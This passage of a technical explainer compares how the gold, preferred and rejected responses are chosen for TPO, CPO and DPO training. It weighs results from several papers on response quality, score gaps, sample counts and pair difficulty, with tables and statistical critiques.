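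The experiment is also harsher than real noise in one respect, because random errors rarely swap the second-best response with the worst, and no working judge gets every comparison backwards. A more realistic test would add errors to the judge's scores and then select the gold, preferred and rejected responses from the resulting ranking.

### More gold responses before DPO

If TPO's advantage comes from imitation, DPO might catch up when the model imitates more gold responses beforehand. Saeidi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 gold responses, then applying DPO to 10,000 pairs each time. They compared the results with those of TPO on 10,000 triples without separate fine-tuning. MMLU-Pro, in the table below, consists of exam questions from many subjects.

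| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MixEval-Hard | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000, then DPO | 36.7 | 28.8 | 25.9 | 6.1 |
| SFT on 20,000, then DPO | 49.8 | 35.8 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| SFT on 40,000, then DPO | 46.8 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 7.8 |
| TPO on 10,000 triples | 52.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 6.7 |

Doubling the number of gold responses narrowed the gap on GSM8K from 15.5 points to 2.4. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance can easily produce a two-point difference between models of this quality. On Arena-Hard, DPO overtook TPO. TPO's advantage over a well-prepared DPO model is much smaller than its advantage over one prepared with the same 10,000 examples, at least on these two benchmarks.

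The 40,000 run is harder to explain, because it scored lower than the 20,000 run on three of the four benchmarks. The fine-tuned models' scores were just as erratic before DPO. They solved 27.7 per cent of GSM8K after 10,000 gold responses, 20.3 per cent after 20,000 and 39.2 per cent after 40,000, so the weakest model before DPO became the best after it. Fluctuations this large suggest that repeating the experiment could change any of the scores by several points.

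TPO still needed fewer examples. With one pass per stage, the rule of thumb for computing time gives 140,000 units for SFT on 20,000 gold responses followed by DPO on 10,000 pairs, and 90,000 for TPO on 10,000 triples. Needing fewer examples matters most when gold responses are scarce. A developer with 20,000 gold responses but only 10,000 good comparisons can use all the gold responses in a separate SFT stage, but only 10,000 of them in TPO, which needs a preferred and a rejected response for each.

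## Which response to mark as preferred

A developer who wants the model to imitate the best response can also mark that response as preferred, or can use it only for imitation and mark a lower-ranked response as preferred. In the autumn leaves example, the choice is between A over D and B over D. TPO uses B over D, but its inventors also tried preferred responses from further down the ranking.

### The best response in both roles

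Using the best response as both the gold and the preferred answer gives the loss that Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO). They had already built ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, by fine-tuning on human translations. Supervised fine-tuning limits a model to the quality of the translations it imitates, and some of the human ones were poor. One reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining that CEP is Haiti's electoral council. Both ALMA and GPT-4 wrote out the name.

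For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues built a ranked set of three:

1. They took the human translation and added one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA.
2. Two scoring models rated each translation against the source sentence, and the researchers averaged the two scores.
3. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They dropped the one in the middle.

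One scoring model rated ALMA's translation above the human one in 73 per cent of cases for translations into English and 42 per cent for translations from English. The other did so in 60 and 35 per cent of cases, respectively.

The loss starts from DPO. Xu and colleagues replace the frozen model with a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability, so its two terms cancel. They then add an imitation term for the preferred response, to keep the model close to the preferred translations. With the implicit score $s_\theta$ defined as in TPO, the loss is

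$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

This is the TPO loss with $\alpha$ set to 1 and the same text used as both the gold and the preferred response. Xu and colleagues trained on about 22,000 sentence pairs and changed only 0.1 per cent of ALMA's parameters. They report that the resulting model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of an annual translation competition. However, two of the three models used to score the systems in their main comparison were also used to choose the training pairs, which favours a model trained on those pairs.

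### The claim that CPO's two terms conflict

Saeidi and colleagues object that CPO's two terms work against each other. The imitation term should make the preferred response more likely, but they saw that response's probability fall during training, which they call an optimization conflict. They explain in an appendix that one term maximises a log-probability that the other minimises.

The formula doesn't support that explanation, because both terms of CPO raise the log-probability of the preferred response. The earlier example with 300-token responses shows how their effects add up if $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the imitation term averages over tokens. A and B each have a log-probability of −300, and D has −350.

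| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, A over D | +0.0071 | 0 | −0.0038 |
| TPO, B over D | +0.0033 | +0.0038 | −0.0038 |

CPO and TPO apply the same total upward push, but CPO puts all of it on A, while TPO divides it between A and B. If A still becomes less likely under CPO, the likely cause is an effect that Razin and colleagues found in DPO, where pushing down the rejected response also pushes down a similar preferred response. TPO's preference term has the same weakness, but TPO leaves A out of the comparison, so the response most exposed to this effect is B, whose probability matters less.

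TPO outperformed CPO in most of the experiments, but none isolates the choice of preferred response. In the runs on base models, Saeidi and colleagues first fine-tuned the CPO model on the gold responses and then trained it on the second-best against the worst, so CPO was imitating the second-best response while TPO imitated the best. For the instruction-tuned models, they used a CPO model that the SimPO researchers had trained with their own settings and published. They also state that two distinct responses work much better than one used twice, but the comparison they cite has no run with one response used twice.

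A clean test would train on the same triples with the same constraints and change only the preferred response. In TRL, a developer can run this test by copying the "reference" text into the "chosen" field, which is a mistake in ordinary TPO training.

### The price of holding the best response back

Preferring the second-best response narrows the comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap to the rejected response, in standard deviations, shrinks most in small ranked sets:

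| Responses per prompt | Best over worst | Second-best over worst | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.33 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 29% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 3.05 | 14% |

The judge is more likely to get the order wrong when the gap between two scores is narrower. If errors account for half of the variance in the scores, a pair 2.06 standard deviations apart is in the wrong order 7 per cent of the time, and a pair 1.33 apart 17 per cent of the time. CPO's data has only three translations per sentence, so using them as separate gold, preferred and rejected answers would have halved the gap between preferred and rejected.

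The preferred response itself also gets worse. Whether that matters, or only the gap does, is disputed.

### Second, third or fourth

Saeidi and colleagues tested which response to mark as preferred. They used the sets of five responses per prompt from their experiments with instruction-tuned models, ranked by ArmoRM for Llama 3 8B and by PairRM for Mistral 7B. They always used the best response as gold and the worst as rejected, and varied whether the preferred response was the second, third or fourth.

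| Preferred response | Arena-Hard, Llama | MixEval-Hard, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral | MixEval-Hard, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of five | 42.0 | 40.4 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Third of five | 42.4 | 41.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 |
| Fourth of five | 38.9 | 38.6 | 27.2 | 39.4 |

The second-best response doesn't come first in any column. The third is slightly ahead for Llama and the fourth for Mistral.

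Most of these differences are too small to rank the three options. Saeidi and colleagues also trained the Llama models with 4 triples per graphics processor instead of 2, keeping the total batch at 256. This change should give nearly the same updates, but the Arena-Hard scores fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points, to 40.6, 40.8 and 38.2. (The paper says that smaller batches per device hurt, but the scores were higher with the smaller batches.) The paper also reports the fourth response's score under the original set-up as 38.9 in one table and 39.4 in another. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a score near 42 has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone.

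The only difference that stands out is on Llama, where marking the fourth response as preferred scores 2.4 to 3.5 points lower than marking any of the others, with either batch size. Mistral doesn't show the same gap.

Saeidi and colleagues favour marking the third response as preferred, and suggest that TPO's resilience to judge errors explains its score. That resilience could explain why choosing a lower-ranked response does no harm, but not why it helps, because the comparison with the rejected response becomes less reliable. Under the same assumption about judge errors, and at the average gap for each rank, the preferred response is really worse than the rejected one 12 per cent of the time for the second response, 21 per cent for the third and 32 per cent for the fourth.

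Accuracy on GSM8K was just as insensitive to the choice of preferred response. The Llama model solved 68.7 per cent of the problems before training, and 77.2, 77.8 and 78.2 per cent after training with the second, third and fourth response as the preferred one, respectively. Accuracy therefore rose substantially even when the preferred response came from below the middle of the ranking. These runs include no model trained only to imitate the gold responses, so the imitation term may account for the entire gain.

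### Gold and preferred responses with the same score

In a further experiment, Saeidi and colleagues collected 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback for which GPT-4 had given the gold and preferred responses the same overall score and the rejected response a score at least half a point lower. They trained Llama 3 8B on these triples and compared it with the model trained on 10,000 ordinary triples.

| Triples | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
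|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold better than preferred | 52.2 | 37.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 31.2 |
| Gold and preferred tied | 51.5 | 37.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 32.0 |

The model trained on ties scored slightly lower on GSM8K and MT-Bench and slightly higher on the other chat benchmarks. It also wrote slightly shorter answers, averaging 642 tokens instead of 683. The two datasets contain different prompts, so a benefit from better preferred responses could have offset a loss from less informative prompts. Still, TPO doesn't seem to need a gold response that is better than the preferred one.

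### The case for a good preferred response

Research on pairs has produced clearer effects. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred response largely determines the result. Their theory describes the model that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of the preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, then

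$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO trains a model to distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one, and the best available evidence is how much more often a text occurs among preferred responses than among rejected ones. Training therefore raises the probability of texts that are more common among preferred responses. If $\beta$ is 1 and the frozen model wrote the rejected responses, the frozen model's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels with the distribution of rejected responses $\pi_l$, and the result is exactly the distribution of preferred responses $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't be expected to write much better responses than the preferred ones it trained on.

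They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, at the stage after supervised fine-tuning. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers kept the worst response as the rejected one and changed the preferred one. These are the scores on a version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that corrects for the length of the answers, averaged over three runs:

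| Preferred response (rejected: fifth) | 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts | 4,603 Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Fourth of five | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Third of five | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Second of five | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best of five | 36.5 | 20.9 |

Pan and colleagues found that marking the second-best response as preferred, instead of the best, lowered scores by 5.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.5 on Open Assistant. Saeidi and colleagues made nearly the same comparison between the second, third and fourth responses and saw no steady decline. This may be because the imitation term in TPO already supplies what a weaker preferred response lacks. The results may also differ because Pan and colleagues mixed responses from many models, which vary more in quality than Saeidi and colleagues' five samples from one model.

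If the rejected response stays the same, a better preferred response also widens the gap between the two, so the effects of quality and gap can't be separated using the table. Pan and colleagues therefore built sets of UltraFeedback pairs that varied one and held the other nearly constant. Both are measured in points on the reward model's scale.

| What changed | Preferred response's score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
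|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, at a wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Quality, at a narrow gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Gap, with better preferred responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Gap, with weaker preferred responses | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

Improving the preferred response raised the benchmark score by 2.3 to 4.0 points per point of reward, while widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. The effect is mostly on chat quality. On GSM8K, training on the better preferred responses raised scores by 0.7 and 2.8 points.

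Pan and colleagues also show that DPO turns into imitation when the current model writes the rejected responses during training. For small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half. The gradient of a model's log-probability, averaged over its own responses, is zero, because it is impossible to raise the probability of everything the model writes. The rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones plus a mild pull towards the frozen model. In their experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.8 for plain fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. A developer who trains in this way has good reason to mark the best response as preferred.

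### The case for a clear difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, hypothesize instead that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, the "delta", even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. The hypothesis holds if supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses doesn't help or does harm, but preference training on the pairs improves the model beyond the level of those responses.

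One deliberately artificial experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning pulled the model towards three headings, while DPO trained it to add more, until nearly every word was a heading. The same effect can therefore push a model far past what a developer wants.

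The gains in general quality were smaller. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and marked its answers as preferred over those of the weaker Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model on these pairs with DPO raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

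Their largest experiment used the same Tülu 3 starting model as Pan and colleagues. The original recipe generates responses with strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and pays about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead preferred the responses of a small Qwen 2.5 model over those of an even smaller one and used no judge. The averages over 11 benchmarks were:

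| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model being trained on its responses. After training, that model scored six points higher. GPT-4o rated the Qwen model's responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the preferred responses in the original data.

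Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for a simple classifier. They represent the student and each teacher as directions in space, with accuracy depending on the angle to the correct direction. Preferring one teacher's labels over another's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the correct direction whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. The teachers' errors can move the student the wrong way, but in a space with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors. If the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows that the effect is possible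 but not how often it occurs.

### How far the two positions agree

The formula from Pan and colleagues leaves room for the gains that Geng and colleagues saw. Its exponent is $1/\beta$, and developers commonly set $\beta$ to 0.1 or lower, so the exponent is at least 10. In this invented example, the frozen model writes the rejected responses, and the preferred ones are only a little better:

| Kind of response | Frozen model | Preferred responses | Best model at $\beta$ = 1 | Best model at $\beta$ = 0.1 |
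|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | below 0.01 |

At $\beta$ = 1, the trained model's responses can be no better than the preferred responses. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the small difference between the two distributions grows into a large improvement. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the result lies between the last two columns.

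The experiments also overlap more than the titles suggest. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may already have been wide enough, which would explain why widening them helped so little.

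Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred responses matters up to a point. When these came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose responses were clearly worse than the student's, the gains were smaller than expected from the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little to the average score across 11 benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0, which Pan and colleagues rely on for most of their case, is more sensitive to the quality of the preferred responses.

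Taking the preferred responses from a larger model did not always help either. When responses from a 72-billion-parameter model were preferred over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the student ended up worse than before, and both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

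For a triple, these results suggest that the preferred response should be at least as good as what the model writes by itself and clearly better than the rejected one. If the five responses come from the model in training, the second-best meets the first requirement on average, the third is borderline, and the fourth does not meet it. This fits the Llama scores on Arena-Hard but not the Mistral ones. The best response meets both requirements most easily, and no published result shows that a triple must leave it out of the comparison.

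### Use in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a released model, applied the delta idea. According to the report *Olmo 3* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on a set of good responses had stopped helping, so the developers paired those responses with much worse ones and ran DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on the same pairs, says that a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The gap was wide, but the preferred responses were also strong, so Olmo 3 doesn't test whether weak ones would work.

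Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, it scored lower after DPO on the same pairs than it had after SFT. When the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over those parts, DPO improved the responses without harming the model's reasoning.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training on pairs from a single strong and a single weak model often improves a model only slightly. Five such datasets improved Qwen2 1.5B by 0.55 points on average over seven benchmarks, while a mixed preference dataset designed for a small OLMo 2 model improved Qwen2 1.5B by 3.18. Pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, the two models used in Olmo 3's data, gained only 0.17 points despite the wide gap between them. A gap in average quality is therefore not enough to predict the gain, and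 a developer who picks the preferred response by its score alone may overlook the variety of the data.

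## Which response to mark as rejected

DPO widens the gap in likelihood between two responses mostly by making the rejected one less likely, so the choice of rejected response largely determines which mistakes the model learns to avoid. Suppose B is the preferred answer about autumn leaves. Rejecting D, which blames rust, teaches the model not to give a false cause, while rejecting C, the remark about cold weather, teaches it to explain more fully. TPO and the usual rule for pairs reject the lowest-ranked response, which is D.

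### The case for the lowest response

Rejecting the lowest-ranked response leaves the widest gap between the two answers in a pair, so the judge's errors rarely reverse their order. Results with small ranked sets also favour this rule. Xiao and colleagues trained four models with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model answered every prompt several times, ArmoRM scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. They tested the trained models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of questions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a GPT-4 model's, corrected for length.

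| Model | Before DPO | Best against worst of 2 | Best against worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

If response scores follow a bell curve, going from two samples to five about doubles the expected gap between the best and worst scores, from 1.13 to 2.33 standard deviations. But the preferred response also improves with more samples, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a worse rejected response.

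### More samples and worse results

If a wider gap were always better, drawing more responses would keep improving the model. Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, and found no steady improvement in any of the four models. The score of the fine-tuned Llama model fluctuated, Mistral Instruct improved slightly and then declined, and Llama Instruct lost ground clearly:

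| Samples per prompt | Llama 3 8B Instruct, best against worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 |
| 200 | 43.1 |
| 400 | 42.0 |

The best response improves as more are drawn, so the rejected one is probably the cause of the falling scores. The worst of 400 answers is an outlier. It might repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, or switch language halfway. The model can learn to tell such a text from a good answer within a few steps, after which the pair adds almost nothing to DPO's gradient. Training against such answers is also of little use because the model so rarely writes them. A false explanation that it gives one time in ten would be a better choice for the rejected response.

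The training loss fits this account. With 200 samples, the loss fell furthest on best-against-worst pairs, yet the resulting models were not the best, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They also argue mathematically that the expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ normally distributed rewards is roughly $2\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations, so it grows with $n$, and a loss that depends on the gap eventually saturates. However, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the implicit scores of the model in training. Their argument explains why outliers might be easy to separate but doesn't prove that they are. The paper shows none of the rejected texts, so their exact faults can only be inferred.

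### Seven positions on the reward scale

To find a better rejected response, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven by score: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven make 21 pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is the preferred one. The researchers trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 models.

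The best results usually came from preferring the response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two standard deviations below it. Llama 3 8B Instruct then scored 48.18, about 3 points more than with the usual rule and five samples, and 5 points more than with that rule and 200 samples. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the score dropped to 34.63. None of the 84 models scored lower after DPO than before it, even with a poorly chosen pair.

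The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Preferred: the best of 400 | Preferred: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
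| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 | none |

In Xiao and colleagues' table, the clearest harm comes from rejecting either the very worst response or one nearly as good as the preferred response. This supports a looser rule than their conclusion that rejecting at two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. With 805 questions, a score near 48 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the three positions from the mean downwards are hard to tell apart when the best response is preferred. Zephyr's random rejected response lies 0.34 standard deviations below the mean on average, between the two harmful extremes.

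The score rises from 43.1 in the first row to 48.1 in the second, and the width of the gap can't explain the difference. With 200 samples, the best response is 5.5 standard deviations above the lowest and 4.75 above the one at −2 standard deviations, so the gap shrinks by only 14 per cent.

An extra test with targets at three and four standard deviations below the mean gave 44.1 and 43.6, close to the result for the lowest response. This adds little, because if scores are normally distributed, 76 per cent of sets of 200 responses have none more than three standard deviations below the mean, and in those sets the response closest to either target is the lowest one.

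### The worst of five random responses

Selecting by distance from the mean needs many samples, so Xiao and colleagues also propose the simpler rule of preferring the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. Drawing more samples then improves the preferred response without changing how bad the rejected one is.

They describe the worst of five responses as an effective proxy for the response at −2 standard deviations, but it isn't a close match if scores follow a bell curve. The worst of five then averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. It reaches −2 or lower for only 11 per cent of prompts, and for 42 per cent it is less than one standard deviation below the mean. A random group would need about 27 responses for its worst to average −2.

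The rule can still work, because rejecting at −1 did nearly as well as rejecting at −2. The rejected response only needs to fall somewhere in the broad middle.

The evidence for the rule is encouraging but weaker than the headline suggests. Scores rose with the number of samples for all four models, except for a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. With Skywork, a different reward model, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose and then levelled off. On GSM8K, the same model solved 76.9 per cent of the problems with 5 samples per prompt and 77.3 per cent with 200, so the extra samples had no clear benefit for mathematics.

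Xiao and colleagues compare a model trained with 400 samples per prompt with the DPO model that Meng and colleagues had trained from the same starting model with five. The new model scored 49.1 and the older one 48.2. The new model's scores match those for rejecting at −2, so the comparison seems to test that choice instead of the worst-of-five rule. The older model also beat Xiao and colleagues' own five-sample version by 3 points. Two implementations of the usual rule therefore differ as much as the usual rule and the new one, which is a reason to treat the 3-point gain with caution. Going from 5 samples to 200 also requires 40 times as many responses.

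### A clear gap between similar responses

Wang and colleagues concluded that a model can learn the style of the preferred responses instead of their quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore look for pairs with a large difference in quality and small differences in everything else. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

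where

- $r_\Delta$ is the score gap, according to a reward model.
- $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.
- $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities under the frozen model, without its sign.

The rule is therefore to calculate DCRM for every pair of responses and train on the pair with the highest value. The researchers call this best-of-$N^2$ pairing, because $N$ responses can fill the preferred and rejected roles in $N \times N$ ways.

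The choice of rejected answer depends on the judge's scale. In the autumn-leaves example, suppose that A and B differ by 12 edits and 10 units of log-probability, and A and D by 60 edits and 30 units. On the ten-point scale, A over B has a DCRM of 0.0100 and A over D 0.0054, so the rule rejects B, the second-best answer. Dividing all the scores by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the rule then rejects D. The numerator can't exceed 0.5 and is already 0.45 at a gap of three points, so on a ten-point scale the choice depends almost entirely on the distances. Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM, whose gaps averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in their datasets. At that size the numerator is about a quarter of the gap. A developer with a different judge should rescale that judge's scores before computing DCRM.

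To test the measure, the researchers trained three small chat models with DPO on several kinds of pairs. They then correlated each dataset's average DCRM with the gain in length-controlled win rate. The correlation was 0.59, so DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation in the gains. The correlations were 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. DCRM's correlation with gains on other benchmarks was lower, at 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench.

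The table compares best-of-$N^2$ pairing with choosing the pair of responses with the widest score gap. Each model that supplied responses generated five per prompt. When two models supplied responses, the preferred and rejected responses had to come from different models.

| Source of the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 22.4 to 22.4 | 22.8 to 24.8 | 27.0 to 28.1 |
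| Mistral 7B | 15.5 to 17.4 | 19.4 to 21.7 | 23.0 to 26.7 |
| Two other models | 16.2 to 16.8 | 21.7 to 24.5 | 24.4 to 26.1 |

The new rule never did worse than the old one, and scored 1.8 points higher on average. It narrowed the score gap slightly and made the texts noticeably more similar. For Llama 3.2 1B's own responses, the score gap shrank by 15 per cent, the edit distance by 18 per cent and the difference in log-probability by almost half. Llama 2 7B gained nothing from its own responses, perhaps because they were already similar.

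Choosing pairs by similarity alone works poorly. When Huang and Goyal dropped the score gap from the formula and picked the two most similar responses, Llama 2 7B scored 14.8, well below the 22.4 it reached with either rule. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that training on very similar pairs can make the preferred response less likely.

The worst results came from always preferring one model's answers to another's without a judge. Llama 2 7B, trained to prefer Gemma 2 9B's answers to Mistral 7B's, began to fill its answers with emojis, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 10.4 to 9.0. The published scores for Llama 3.2 1B on the same answer pairs conflict. The main table gives a length-controlled win rate of 10.3, below the starting score of 14.2, while the appendix gives 17.8 and lists the 10.3 under a different pair of models.

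### Easy pairs or hard pairs

The choice of rejected response also decides how difficult a pair is for the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, propose training only on the easier pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each with DPO.
2. Calculate each model's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen.
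3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six models in all and three losses for each pair.
4. Rank the pairs by average loss and keep the half with the lowest.
5. Train the final model on those pairs, from easy to hard.

Difficulty seems to be a stable property of a pair. In 40 runs with four models and different subsets of the data, the order in which the models learned to rank the two responses in each of the same 300 test pairs was much the same.

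On Hugging Face's version of UltraFeedback, which has one pair per prompt, Selective DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B and 24.9% with Llama 3 8B. Plain DPO scored 15.1% and 18.2%, but those figures come from the SimPO paper, not from matching runs. The trained models also tended to write longer answers, and the larger gains that Gao and colleagues emphasise, of 9 to 16 points, are in the uncorrected win rate.

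They argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In tests with Qwen 2.5 models, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40 per cent, which didn't help. This rules out the possibility that most of those labels were reversed, but some pairs could still be ties. If two responses are equally good, the label is random, and swapping it leaves it random. Some hard pairs may therefore contain nothing for a model of any size to learn.

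Discarding the hard pairs lowered scores in mathematics. Mistral 7B solved 30.4 per cent of GSM8K after plain DPO and 14.5 per cent after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6 per cent. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with plain DPO.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They measure the gap between DPO's implicit scores for the two responses and keep the 10 per cent of pairs where it is smallest. Selective DPO's measure, the DPO loss, depends on the same gap. A small gap means a high loss, so each method keeps pairs from the end of the scale that the other discards.

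| | Selective DPO | Implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models that measure difficulty | Six, trained on halves of the same data | A finished DPO model and its starting point |
| Pairs kept | The easiest 50% | The hardest 10% |
| Reason | Hard pairs exceed the model's capacity | Hard pairs have larger gradients |

The gradient argument relies on the weight DPO gives each pair, which shrinks as the gap grows. The weight is therefore largest when the gap is negative, meaning that the rejected response has the higher score. A pair with a gap of −2 has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.48 for a gap of 0.1. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because they reverse the judge's preference, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts the most negative gaps first. The 10 per cent may therefore include many of the pairs that the judge labelled wrongly.

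The method did well all the same. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which started at 2.6, on subsets of four preference datasets:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

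The advantage over a random 10 per cent is consistent but small, at 0.9 to 1.3 points. A random tenth does almost as well as the full dataset, so these experiments leave little room for any selection method to beat a random sample. They don't refute Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half of the pairs and warn that keeping only the very easiest hurts performance, but Qi and colleagues kept only a tenth. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which differs from its inventors' description.

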